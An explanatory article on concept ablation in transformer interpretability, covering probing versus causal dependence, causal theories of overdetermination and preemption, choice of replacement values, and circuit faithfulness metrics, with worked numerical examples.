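# Ablating learned concepts to test what a model depends on

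## What is a concept ablation and how is one run?

In an ablation, a researcher replaces one of a trained neural network's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) with a value that lacks some piece of information, runs the rest of the network, and records how the output changes. In a concept ablation, the missing information is a concept, meaning a property that a person can name, such as "this word is a verb" or "this review is positive". If the output changes, the network may depend on the concept, and if it stays the same, the network may not depend on it. Both inferences can be wrong, and much of the research on ablation is about how they go wrong.

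Ablation resembles an older method in neuroscience, in which researchers damage part of an animal's brain and observe what the animal can no longer do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out the parallel in *The Hydra Effect*. Neural networks are much easier to study this way because an experimenter can see and change any number in the network and rerun the same input as often as needed.

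### The parts of a transformer

Most models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each vector has 8,192 entries. Each layer adds its output to this vector instead of replacing it, which is why researchers call the vector the residual stream.

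A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, and uses them to bring information from those positions to the current one. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. If z is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output, then layer l computes

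z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the last vector is a sum of everything the layers added, an experimenter can remove one term and see what difference it made.

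### Concepts, directions and components

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If v is a vector of length one in that direction, the dot product h·v measures how much of the concept an activation h contains. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings and lists counterexamples. A direction or unit that researchers take to represent one concept is called a feature.

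How you delete a feature depends on what kind it is. For a direction v, the experimenter usually subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v. Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The experimenter deletes one of these features by setting its coefficient to zero, which removes its term from the sum. Some classifiers, mostly for images, compare their input with prototypes, which are stored vectors that each represent a typical example or part. Ablating a prototype means removing its similarity score from the final tally.

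All of these differ from ablating a component. Ablating an attention head removes everything that head writes but leaves what other heads write about the same concept. A concept ablation targets one kind of information and may have to remove it from many components and positions. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that deleting a single sentiment direction while a model classified film reviews removed 76% of its above-chance accuracy, and nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone. The model had stored the sentiment of the preceding words at punctuation marks, which have no sentiment of their own. Deleting the direction only at emotional words would have missed this.

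### A projection by hand

Take an activation with just two entries, h = (2, 1), and let the concept lie along v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The amount of the concept present is h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Directional projection subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h·v)v = (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

As a check, h′·v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along v.

Now suppose the model computes a logit with the linear readout w = (1, 2), which adds the first entry to twice the second. The logit is 2 + 2 = 4 before the ablation and 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 after it, a fall of 4.4. In general the change equals −(h·v)(w·v), where h·v is the amount of the concept in the activation and w·v is the readout's sensitivity to it. Here that is −2.0 × 2.2 = −4.4.

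A different readout, (4, −3), gives 8 − 3 = 5 before the ablation and 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 afterwards. The result doesn't change because this readout is at right angles to v. The concept was just as present in h as with the previous readout, and anyone could have recovered it by computing h·v, but the model didn't use it.

### Readable is not the same as used

That second readout is the reason ablation exists. For years, the standard way to study a concept inside a network was to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether anything later in the network depends on it.

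In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of their models still recovered tense with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% after training on a same-sized set with an ordinary mix of tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When the encoders started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy was about 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

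In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this worry on BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. To delete a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the property, projected out the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until none could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words, compared with its accuracy of about 94% before the deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

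| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

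Phrase boundaries and part of speech were both easy to read, but removing phrase boundaries didn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words, while removing part of speech lowered it far more than the random deletion did. Probe accuracy was therefore almost no help in predicting whether a removal would do damage. The random control is less informative in the top row because BERT's vectors have only 768 entries. Deleting any 738 directions leaves very little, and the random deletion did nearly as much damage as the targeted one. Elazar and colleagues suggest that removing phrase boundaries may have had no effect because earlier layers had already used the information. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, the same removal lowered accuracy by about a point.

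Newer work has repeatedly found that probes can read information from a model that the model doesn't seem to use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on which opening bracket is still unmatched. A probe could estimate nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth in the base model), but deleting the depth directions from the residual stream had almost no effect. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. However, attention to the correct bracket collapsed when they removed probe-aligned directions from the vectors that attention heads compare to compute their weights, so directions that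 seemed unused in one part of the network were used in another.

A model can also depend on information that probes barely detect. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet swapping those activations between images flipped the answer. A probe's weight vector is also a poor guide to which features affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a truthfulness probe into dictionary features and ablates them. Ablating features chosen partly by their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as ablating the features that best matched the probe's direction.

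### The procedure, step by step

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran the whole sequence on Llama 3.3 70B, and the experiment is a convenient one to follow.

Running a concept ablation involves stating the claim to be tested. In one example, Llama asked a clarifying question in response to 42 of 100 requests with a mildly wrong-headed premise. The claim was that a single direction in the residual stream is necessary for Llama to ask these questions.

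To locate the concept, Jalal-Kamali used a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. It predicted which response would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. A probe on a much smaller model, which had written none of the responses, reached 0.72, so part of the signal is just the prompt's ambiguity. For the ablation, Jalal-Kamali used a simpler estimate of the concept, calculated by taking the average layer 40 activation before a clarifying question, subtracting the average before any other response, and scaling the result to length one.

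This difference of averages picks up anything that separates the two groups of prompts, including differences the researchers didn't intend to capture. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, therefore built matched pairs that differ in one slot, such as a question about "the 2006 film Casino Royale" and the same question without the year. Directions from these pairs changed behaviour more than directions from unrelated collections of prompts, though they added and subtracted the directions rather than ablating them.

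The experimenter also chooses a replacement value, which can change the result considerably. Jalal-Kamali used projection, which sets the activation's component along v to zero. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) resets the activation to its average along the direction, and other experimenters paste in values from a different prompt.

While the model runs, the projection has to be applied wherever the concept might reappear. Jalal-Kamali applied it at all 80 layers because a later layer could otherwise add the direction back.

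**Comparison with a control.** The same prompts were also run on the intact model and on a version with a random direction deleted. With the random direction deleted, the model asked a clarifying question 19 and 23 times out of 50 in two runs, about as often as the intact model (21 and 23). The deletion did change the wording of most replies. This control is lenient, though, because deleting a random direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions typically removes a component only about one ninetieth of a vector's length, and deleting the fitted direction may remove far more. Deleting several directions at once makes the comparison stricter. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed eight emotion directions from two small models. Probes on those directions had classified the sentiment of tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy, but removing the directions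 lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing a matched random set.

**The next step is to measure the behaviour.** Removing the fitted direction reduced clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in the first run, and from 23 to 5 in the second, which swapped the prompts used for fitting and testing. This is decent evidence that the direction contributes to the behaviour, but the remaining questions show that Llama can also ask clarifying questions without it.

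Researchers need to choose their measurements as carefully as the concepts they delete. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) projects empathy directions out of three models and scores the replies for empathy. In the cases where scores from a language-model judge dropped, shorter replies explained most of the drop. A test of fluency alone can also miss serious damage. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude, the model still wrote fluently after researchers suppressed a whole family of concept vectors, but it struggled with complex reasoning.

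### Direct and total effect

When an experimenter changes one component, the components after it receive different inputs and may change too. The experimenter can allow or prevent these later changes, which gives two measures of the component's importance. McGrath and colleagues take their definitions from causal inference. The direct effect is the change in output when the component takes a new value and everything else keeps its value from the original run. The total effect is the change in output when all later components are also allowed to change.

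Suppose that, on the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", attention layer A adds 3 to the logit for "baseball", a later layer B adds half of A's contribution, and nothing else contributes. The logit is then 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Ablating A sets its output to zero. If B is held at its original 1.5, the logit falls to 1.5, so the direct effect is −3. If B is recomputed, it adds half of zero and the logit falls to 0, so the total effect is −4.5. The remaining −1.5 is the indirect effect, which passes through B.

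If B instead adds nothing while A is intact and adds 2 when A's output is missing, the intact logit is 3. The direct effect of removing A is still −3, but the total effect is only −1 because B restores 2 of the 3 lost. An experimenter who looked only at the final output would badly underestimate A's contribution.

McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts like this one. For most prompts and layers, the estimated direct effect was larger than the total effect. Later layers were offsetting the damage, although one might expect them to spread it.

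Concept ablations nearly always measure a total effect, because the rest of the model can respond to the deletion. When v is projected out at every layer, later layers can still respond, but the next projection removes anything they write along v. They can therefore make up for the loss only by carrying the information in another direction.

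## What kind of dependence can an ablation show?

When researchers say that a network depends on a concept, they can mean at least four things, and an ablation directly tests only the third. First, the network may encode the concept, so that a probe can read it from the activations. Second, the concept may contribute to an output, in that later parts of the network use it to help produce that output. Third, it may be necessary, in that the output would change if the concept were missing and everything else worked as usual. Fourth, it may be sufficient, in that adding it to a run where it was missing restores the output.

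Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference between necessity and sufficiency with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. If you replace the head's output with its output on random words, the completion fails, so the head's output is necessary. If you instead run the model on random words and paste in the head's output from "Nobel Peace", the model still doesn't produce "Prize" because "Peace" is missing, so the head's output isn't sufficient. Pasting in the neuron's output from "Nobel Peace" does restore "Prize", because the neuron has already combined both words.

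An ablation tests whether what it removes is necessary, and the result holds only for the network and prompts used. A head that is necessary in one model may not be in another that has a second copy of it.

### The counterfactual account of causation

The reasoning behind ablation goes back to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that when one object causes another, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis made this into a formal theory in 1973, in which an event E depends on an event C if E would happen given C and would not happen without C. Lawyers call the second condition the but-for test. Someone studying a neural network can check this condition by deleting C and running the network again, whereas historians can only imagine the world without C.

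*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers adopted the counterfactual theory of causation but ignored its known exceptions. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation, but that causation can exist without it. So if an ablation removes only the concept and the output changes, the concept was a cause. The concept may still have been a cause if the output stays the same, and Mueller argues that researchers will therefore systematically miss redundant causes.

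### Three small circuits

Suppose A and B are two features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when deleted. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is present, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. In a third circuit, A produces the output by itself, and B is a backup that acts only when A is missing.

A network can build each of these with one ReLU, a standard operation that turns negative numbers into zero. The OR gate is 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), a formula from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The AND gate is ReLU(A + B − 1). The backup circuit is A + ReLU(B − A), where the second term is the backup's output.

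| | A | B | OR output | AND output | Backup writes | Output with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ablation compares one of the lower rows with the top row. In the OR gate, deleting either feature alone does not change the output, so an experimenter who tests one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an outcome has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In a well-known example from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so neither throw counts as a cause under the but-for test.

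In the AND gate, deleting either feature removes 100% of the output. Both features therefore pass the but-for test, although neither can produce any output alone. The size of the drop also doesn't measure a feature's share of the output, because the two shares would then add up to 200%.

Deleting both features and then restoring one means comparing with the bottom row, which reverses the results. Restoring either feature alone brings back the OR gate's output but not the AND gate's. Mueller therefore recommends ablating features where they are active and also injecting them where they are not.

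The backup circuit is a case of preemption, in which one cause acts first and keeps another from acting. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have hit it, Suzy broke the bottle, but it would have broken without her. The last column of the table is identical to the OR column, so you can't distinguish the two circuits by deleting A and B and watching the output, and you have to look at what the backup writes.

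Mueller says that single ablations would find the first cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. The table shows that this is true only if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, single ablations miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the backups found in language models seem to restore only part of what was lost, so single ablations usually still find the main component.

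### Does this happen in real networks?

Real activations vary continuously, so the problem is milder, but it remains. Suppose a later unit uses the logistic function to map its input to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is −2 without A and B, and each of them adds 6. The unit's output is then 0.12 with neither feature, 0.982 with one and 0.99995 with both. Deleting one feature lowers the output by less than 0.02, but deleting both lowers it by 0.88. A researcher who keeps only features with an individual effect above 0.05 would discard both.

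*Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that unchanged behaviour after an intervention may not rule out a role for the representation, because redundancy is so common in networks. But redundancy in general is a weaker condition than overdetermination. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. He also concedes that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add, so each has a measurable effect.

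Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched for OR gates in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. One of their tasks was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for important connections twice, once by deleting connections and once by restoring them, and classified a connection as part of an OR gate if only the restoring search found it. Removing one OR connection had little effect on the output. This is weak evidence, because the deletion search would have found a connection with a large deletion effect, and the connection would then have been labelled differently.

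OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions, as you'd expect if the OR gates were redundant. However, gates that add their inputs contributed considerably more to the output than either kind, which fits Mueller's concession.

Mueller argues that a quicker search that misses redundant causes could miss whole classes of concepts, rather than just a few causes, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

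Concept ablations are less vulnerable to this problem than component ablations, because projecting out a direction removes what every earlier component wrote along it. The problem can still arise if the network also stores the concept along a second direction or has already used it in an earlier layer. Mueller raises this worry about concept-erasure methods that change a single layer, but leaves it for future work.

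### Dependence need not carry along a chain

In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say the hiker survived because of the boulder, since the hiker would have survived without it anyway. Dependence is therefore not transitive, which means C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

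The same thing can happen with features. Suppose feature D directly lowers a logit by 2 and also switches on feature E, which raises the logit by 2. Ablating E lowers the logit by 2. Ablating D removes its direct effect and also switches off E, so the two changes cancel and the logit stays the same, even though D affects E and E affects the logit.

Mueller cites two conditions that together make dependence transitive, so that if C depends on B and B depends on A, then C depends on A. Every path from A to C must run through B, and A must be able to produce every value B can take. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining the results of database queries, likewise finds that causation is transitive when the original cause can affect the outcome only through the intermediate step. Single neurons, heads and dictionary features rarely meet this condition because a transformer has so many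 parallel paths. The whole residual stream comes closer, since everything passes through it, but it explains very little because it holds all of the model's information at once.

This is a problem for researchers who trace chains of features, because if they keep only features whose deletion changes the final output, they can lose the steps that built those features. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small open model that can continue a numbered list from 3 to 4. In an earlier map of this ability, a feature for counting upwards appeared in layer 3 with no inputs. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature instead of on the next token. The new map had features for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after that.

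It also included features that respond to numbered citations, which probably reflect the text used in the search rather than how the model counts. Keeping every local link would soon make the map unreadable. Mueller advises keeping some of them and treating each arrow as a claim about only the two items it connects.

### Testing a cause under altered conditions

Lewis tried to handle preemption by counting C as a cause of E whenever a chain of dependences links them. The hiker shows that this counts too much. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, take a different approach, known as actual causality. They keep the but-for test but allow the investigator to run it under altered background conditions. C is an actual cause of E if it meets three requirements:

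1. C and E both happened.
2. Under some altered setting of other variables, E fails without C. With C in place, E must still happen under that setting, even if the investigator resets other variables on the path to the values they originally had.
3. C contains no unnecessary parts. Without this rule, "lighting a match and sneezing" would be a cause of a forest fire.

In the OR gate, the altered condition is that B is missing. The output is then 1 with A and 0 without it, so A is a cause. By the same argument, B is a cause too. Most people would similarly say that when two rocks hit a bottle together, both cause it to break. The equivalent experiment is to delete B and then test A, which is a simple form of joint ablation.

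The second requirement matters most for backups. If you delete A first, the backup, B, appears essential, even though it wrote 0 in the intact run and so did not help to produce the original output. If you reset B to 0 while A is missing, the output disappears even though B is present, so B fails the requirement. The experiment shows only that B would produce the output if A were missing.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies the test by letting investigators freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. In the backup circuit, if we freeze the backup's output at 0 and delete A, the final output falls from 1 to 0, so A is a cause. Measuring a direct effect is similar, since the experimenter holds all other components at their original values.

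The modified definition differs from the earlier one on the OR gate. With B frozen at 1, deleting A doesn't change the output. The cause is A and B together, and each is only "part of a cause". In the AND gate each is a cause by itself, so the modified definition distinguishes between the two gates.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to GPT-2 on the IOI task, where attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output and other heads serve as their backups. When the researchers swapped in activations from an altered prompt and let all downstream components change in response, the backups seemed more important than the name movers, with an effect of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers. When they also held some downstream components at their original values, the effects were 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for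 the name movers.

### Who chooses the conditions?

Testing for dependence under altered conditions requires a rule for which conditions are allowed, and if the rule is too loose, almost anything can count as a cause. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the antidote caused the drinker to survive, because the drinker would have needed it if the coffee had been poisoned. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that the equations describing a system don't determine what caused what, and adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are. It isn't obvious which internal states of a language model would count as normal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many randomly chosen sets of components to freeze instead of picking one set, but they still have to decide how to sample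 the sets.

What counts as a cause also depends on which variables the causal model includes. The OR and backup formulas give the same output for every combination of A and B, but only the backup formula has an intermediate term for "B without A". Under Halpern's 2015 definition, A is the sole cause if the model includes that term, and A and B are equal parts of a single cause if it doesn't. Anyone can inspect the intermediate values in a real network, but a researcher who works with whole layers may miss the relevant one. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the causal model an advantage because it shifts the debate to which description of the system is best.

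The search also takes a lot of computation. Halpern proves that applying the 2015 definition is NP-complete even for a single candidate cause, so no fast general algorithm is known. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and vastly more combinations of three or more.

Finally, whether something counts as a cause can depend on what alternatives the other cause had. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, the 2015 definition makes her the only cause of Bob's death. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of the cause, although Jane did the same thing in both cases. An experimenter who ablates a feature makes a similar choice when deciding what value to replace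 it with.

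## What should replace the deleted activation?

A transformer has no blank value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so anyone who deletes an activation has to put something in its place. In the earlier worked example, the activation (2, 1) contained 2.0 of the concept, and setting that amount to zero lowered the logit from 4 to −0.4. Suppose the average prompt contains 1.5 of the concept. Setting the amount to 1.5 gives (1.7, 0.6) and a logit of 2.9, a fall of 1.1 instead of 4.4. Neither replacement amount depends on the prompt, but using zero makes the concept look four times as important as using the average does.

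### Five replacement values

In the formulas below, A(x) is the activation being tested on input x, M(x) is the intact model's output, and M(x; a) is the output with a in place of A(x). X is a random input from the test set, X′ is a second, independent one, and E[ ] means the average. The loss L, usually the KL divergence, measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

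| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if this part writes nothing? |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | What happens if its output stops varying with the input? |
| Resample | A(X′) | What happens if its output comes from an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited copy of x | Does the model depend on the detail that the edit changed? |
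| Optimal | The constant a* that minimises E[L(M(X; a), M(X))] | How well could the rest of the model do without any information from this part? |

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They find the replacement constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. They call zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation "total" because the replacement doesn't depend on x. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the counterfactual input π(x) usually shares most of its words with x. For the IOI task, π(x) is the same sentence with different names.

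The methods can give very different results. Suppose, for example, that an activation A is 14 on 90% of inputs and 6 on the rest, and that the probability of the model outputting "yes" is the logistic function of A − 10. In the intact model, that probability is 98.2% on the common inputs and 1.8% on the rare ones.

| Method | Value used | Probability of "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.005% | 8.77 |
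| Resample | 14 or 6 | 98.2% or 1.8% | 0.69 |
| Mean | 13.2 | 96.1% | 0.32 |
| Optimal | 12.05 | 88.6% | 0.27 |

Zero does badly here because it is far below any value the activation normally takes, so the model puts almost all its probability on "no". The best constant produces the model's average prediction, which is the most sensible prediction when you know nothing about the input.

### Deletion and spoofing

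Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the model would have used. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the replacement. This false information can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with the other activations and push later layers into states that never occurred in training.

A simple example shows the difference between removing information from a model and spoofing it, which means giving it false information. Suppose a model has two possible inputs, always gives the right label with certainty, and relies entirely on activation A to tell the inputs apart. If the model lost A and responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half, and its loss would be log 2. If the experimenter instead replaces A with its value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label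 and its loss is infinite. A replacement can therefore spoof the model even when it comes from a real run.

Their main result is that no total ablation can give a smaller loss than the best constant. The proof is short:

1. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the activation on every input. The best constant a* is the one with the smallest g.
2. Any total ablation picks a replacement R without regard to the input. R may be random, as in resampling, or always the same, as in zero ablation.
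3. Since R is independent of the input, the cases where R equals a contain the same mix of inputs as the whole test set. The average loss in those cases is therefore g(a).
4. The overall loss is the average of g(R). No value of g is below g(a*), so their average can't be either.

In the example above, g(14) is 0.386 and g(6) is 3.470. Resampling uses 14 nine times out of ten and 6 otherwise, so the average of g is 0.9 × 0.386 + 0.1 × 3.470 = 0.69, compared with the optimal 0.27. Neither replacement carries any information about the input, so the extra 0.42 must come from spoofing.

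Step 3 fails for counterfactual ablation because the replacement depends on the input, so counterfactual ablation can give a lower loss than optimal ablation. The proof also assumes that the experimenter has found the best constant, but gradient descent may find a worse one. Even the best constant doesn't always remove spoofing completely, because there is no neutral value to choose if every value of an activation conveys specific information.

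### How much of the measured damage was spoofing?

Li and Janson ablated every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the IOI task. They call the resulting loss the ablation gap.

| Method | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
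| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |

For the median component, at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. Many older importance scores came from zeroing heads or neurons, and these can greatly overstate how much a model needs a component. Their ranking may also be wrong, since a component can score highly just because its usual output is far from zero. Scores from mean ablation are more reliable, but two thirds of the typical gap was still spoofing.

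The correlations are weaker evidence than the ratios, since counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth. Li and Janson use it as a reference because it keeps most of the prompt intact and so introduces fewer contradictions. The last column also shows that the two methods don't always agree. The average optimal gap is about an eighth of the average counterfactual gap, but the two are close for the median component, so they must differ greatly on a few components. The unfamiliar names in the counterfactual prompts may spoof those components, or the optimal constant may hide some real dependence.

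The replacement value also affects where researchers locate an ability. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Li and Janson removed the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and restored the original outputs of a few layers at a time. When they removed the subject with random noise, as earlier work had, restoring the best block of five attention layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer, while restoring an apparently unimportant block recovered 7.0% on average. With optimal constants, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, so the important layers stood out much more clearly.

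Zero may be a less harmful replacement in newer models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means, a difference well within the variation between runs. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on grammar. The performance drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Mistral and three other models, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. The high correlations are limited evidence that zero is a safe choice, because the "mean" was a single number averaged over all units in all layers. In those five models it was almost exactly zero, so the two ablations were nearly identical. In GPT-2, average activations are often well away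 from zero, which suggests that zero is an especially bad replacement in the model used for much of the early circuit research.

### Scoring a circuit

The replacement value matters even more when a researcher tests a circuit, a small set of components thought to perform a task. The researcher usually keeps the circuit intact and replaces the activations of everything else. On the IOI task, the circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains. If the intact model gives "Mary" a logit 3 higher than "John" and the circuit alone gives it one 2.61 higher, faithfulness is 87%.

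The original study of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small reported exactly that score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) scored the same circuit again with small changes to the method. The original test replaced whole components (nodes) with their mean outputs on prompts that mention three different names. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections between components (edges) instead, the scores rose sharply, and the median prompt scored well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because the original study described the circuit as a set of connections, so the edge version is the closer test of its claim.

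When Miller and colleagues replaced the mean with activations from individual three-name prompts, the scores fell, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. They call this resample ablation, but it is closer to what Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation, because the prompts share a template. Scores also fell when Miller and colleagues ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit, and rose when they calculated the mean from more prompts. Even with a fixed method, the circuit matched the model only on average, and its score on a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent.

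Some of this variation arises because different replacements test different tasks. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that they understand completely, because its weights come from a compiler instead of training. At each position, it calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which replaces this information with an identical copy, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. Three automatic search methods had failed to recover the model's "true" circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined that circuit with the same kind of ablation that the searches used.

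If every test prompt is a film review, setting the activation along a direction to its average over those prompts removes information about whether each review is positive, but keeps anything the direction encodes about film reviews in general. Setting it to zero removes both.

Tests that keep only the circuit are especially sensitive to the choice of replacement because they replace nearly the whole model, and spoofing from hundreds of components can add up. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components that its method had identified as responsible for a prediction. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the other components were set to zero, but in only 3% when they were given resampled values. When the paper instead deleted the identified components and kept the rest, the choice of replacement changed the result by only seven percentage points. Zeros were the least disruptive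 replacement in the keep-only test but the most disruptive for single components in GPT-2, so it isn't safe to assume that any one method is always the strictest.

### Can an optimised constant hide real dependence?

Optimal ablation gives the lowest score of any total ablation by design, and that score may sometimes be too low. One cause is a lopsided test set. In the earlier example, where 90% of inputs have the higher activation, the optimal gap is 0.27. It would be 0.60 if the two kinds of input were equally common, and 0.04 if 99% of inputs had the higher activation. The activation does the same job in all three cases, but a constant that always signals the common answer does better as that answer becomes more common. Someone testing whether a model depends on a rare concept should therefore balance the prompts.

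The constant may also switch on a mechanism that the intact model never uses. Li and Janson concede that this could happen if several routes lead to the same answer, but they argue that a model is unlikely to keep many dormant mechanisms for a complex task because spare ones waste capacity. In their circuit experiments, with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections intact, optimal constants gave a 32% smaller gap on the IOI task than counterfactual values and an 88% smaller gap than resampling. Li and Janson take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than people had thought. A sceptic could answer that the tuned constants themselves produce some of that behaviour.

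Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that an intervention can activate a unit that natural inputs never activate. They built a small network that classifies inputs as A or B. One unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for every natural input. The standard way to turn a B into an A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the unit output 0.5. The network answers "A" as the experimenter predicted, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising a real A.

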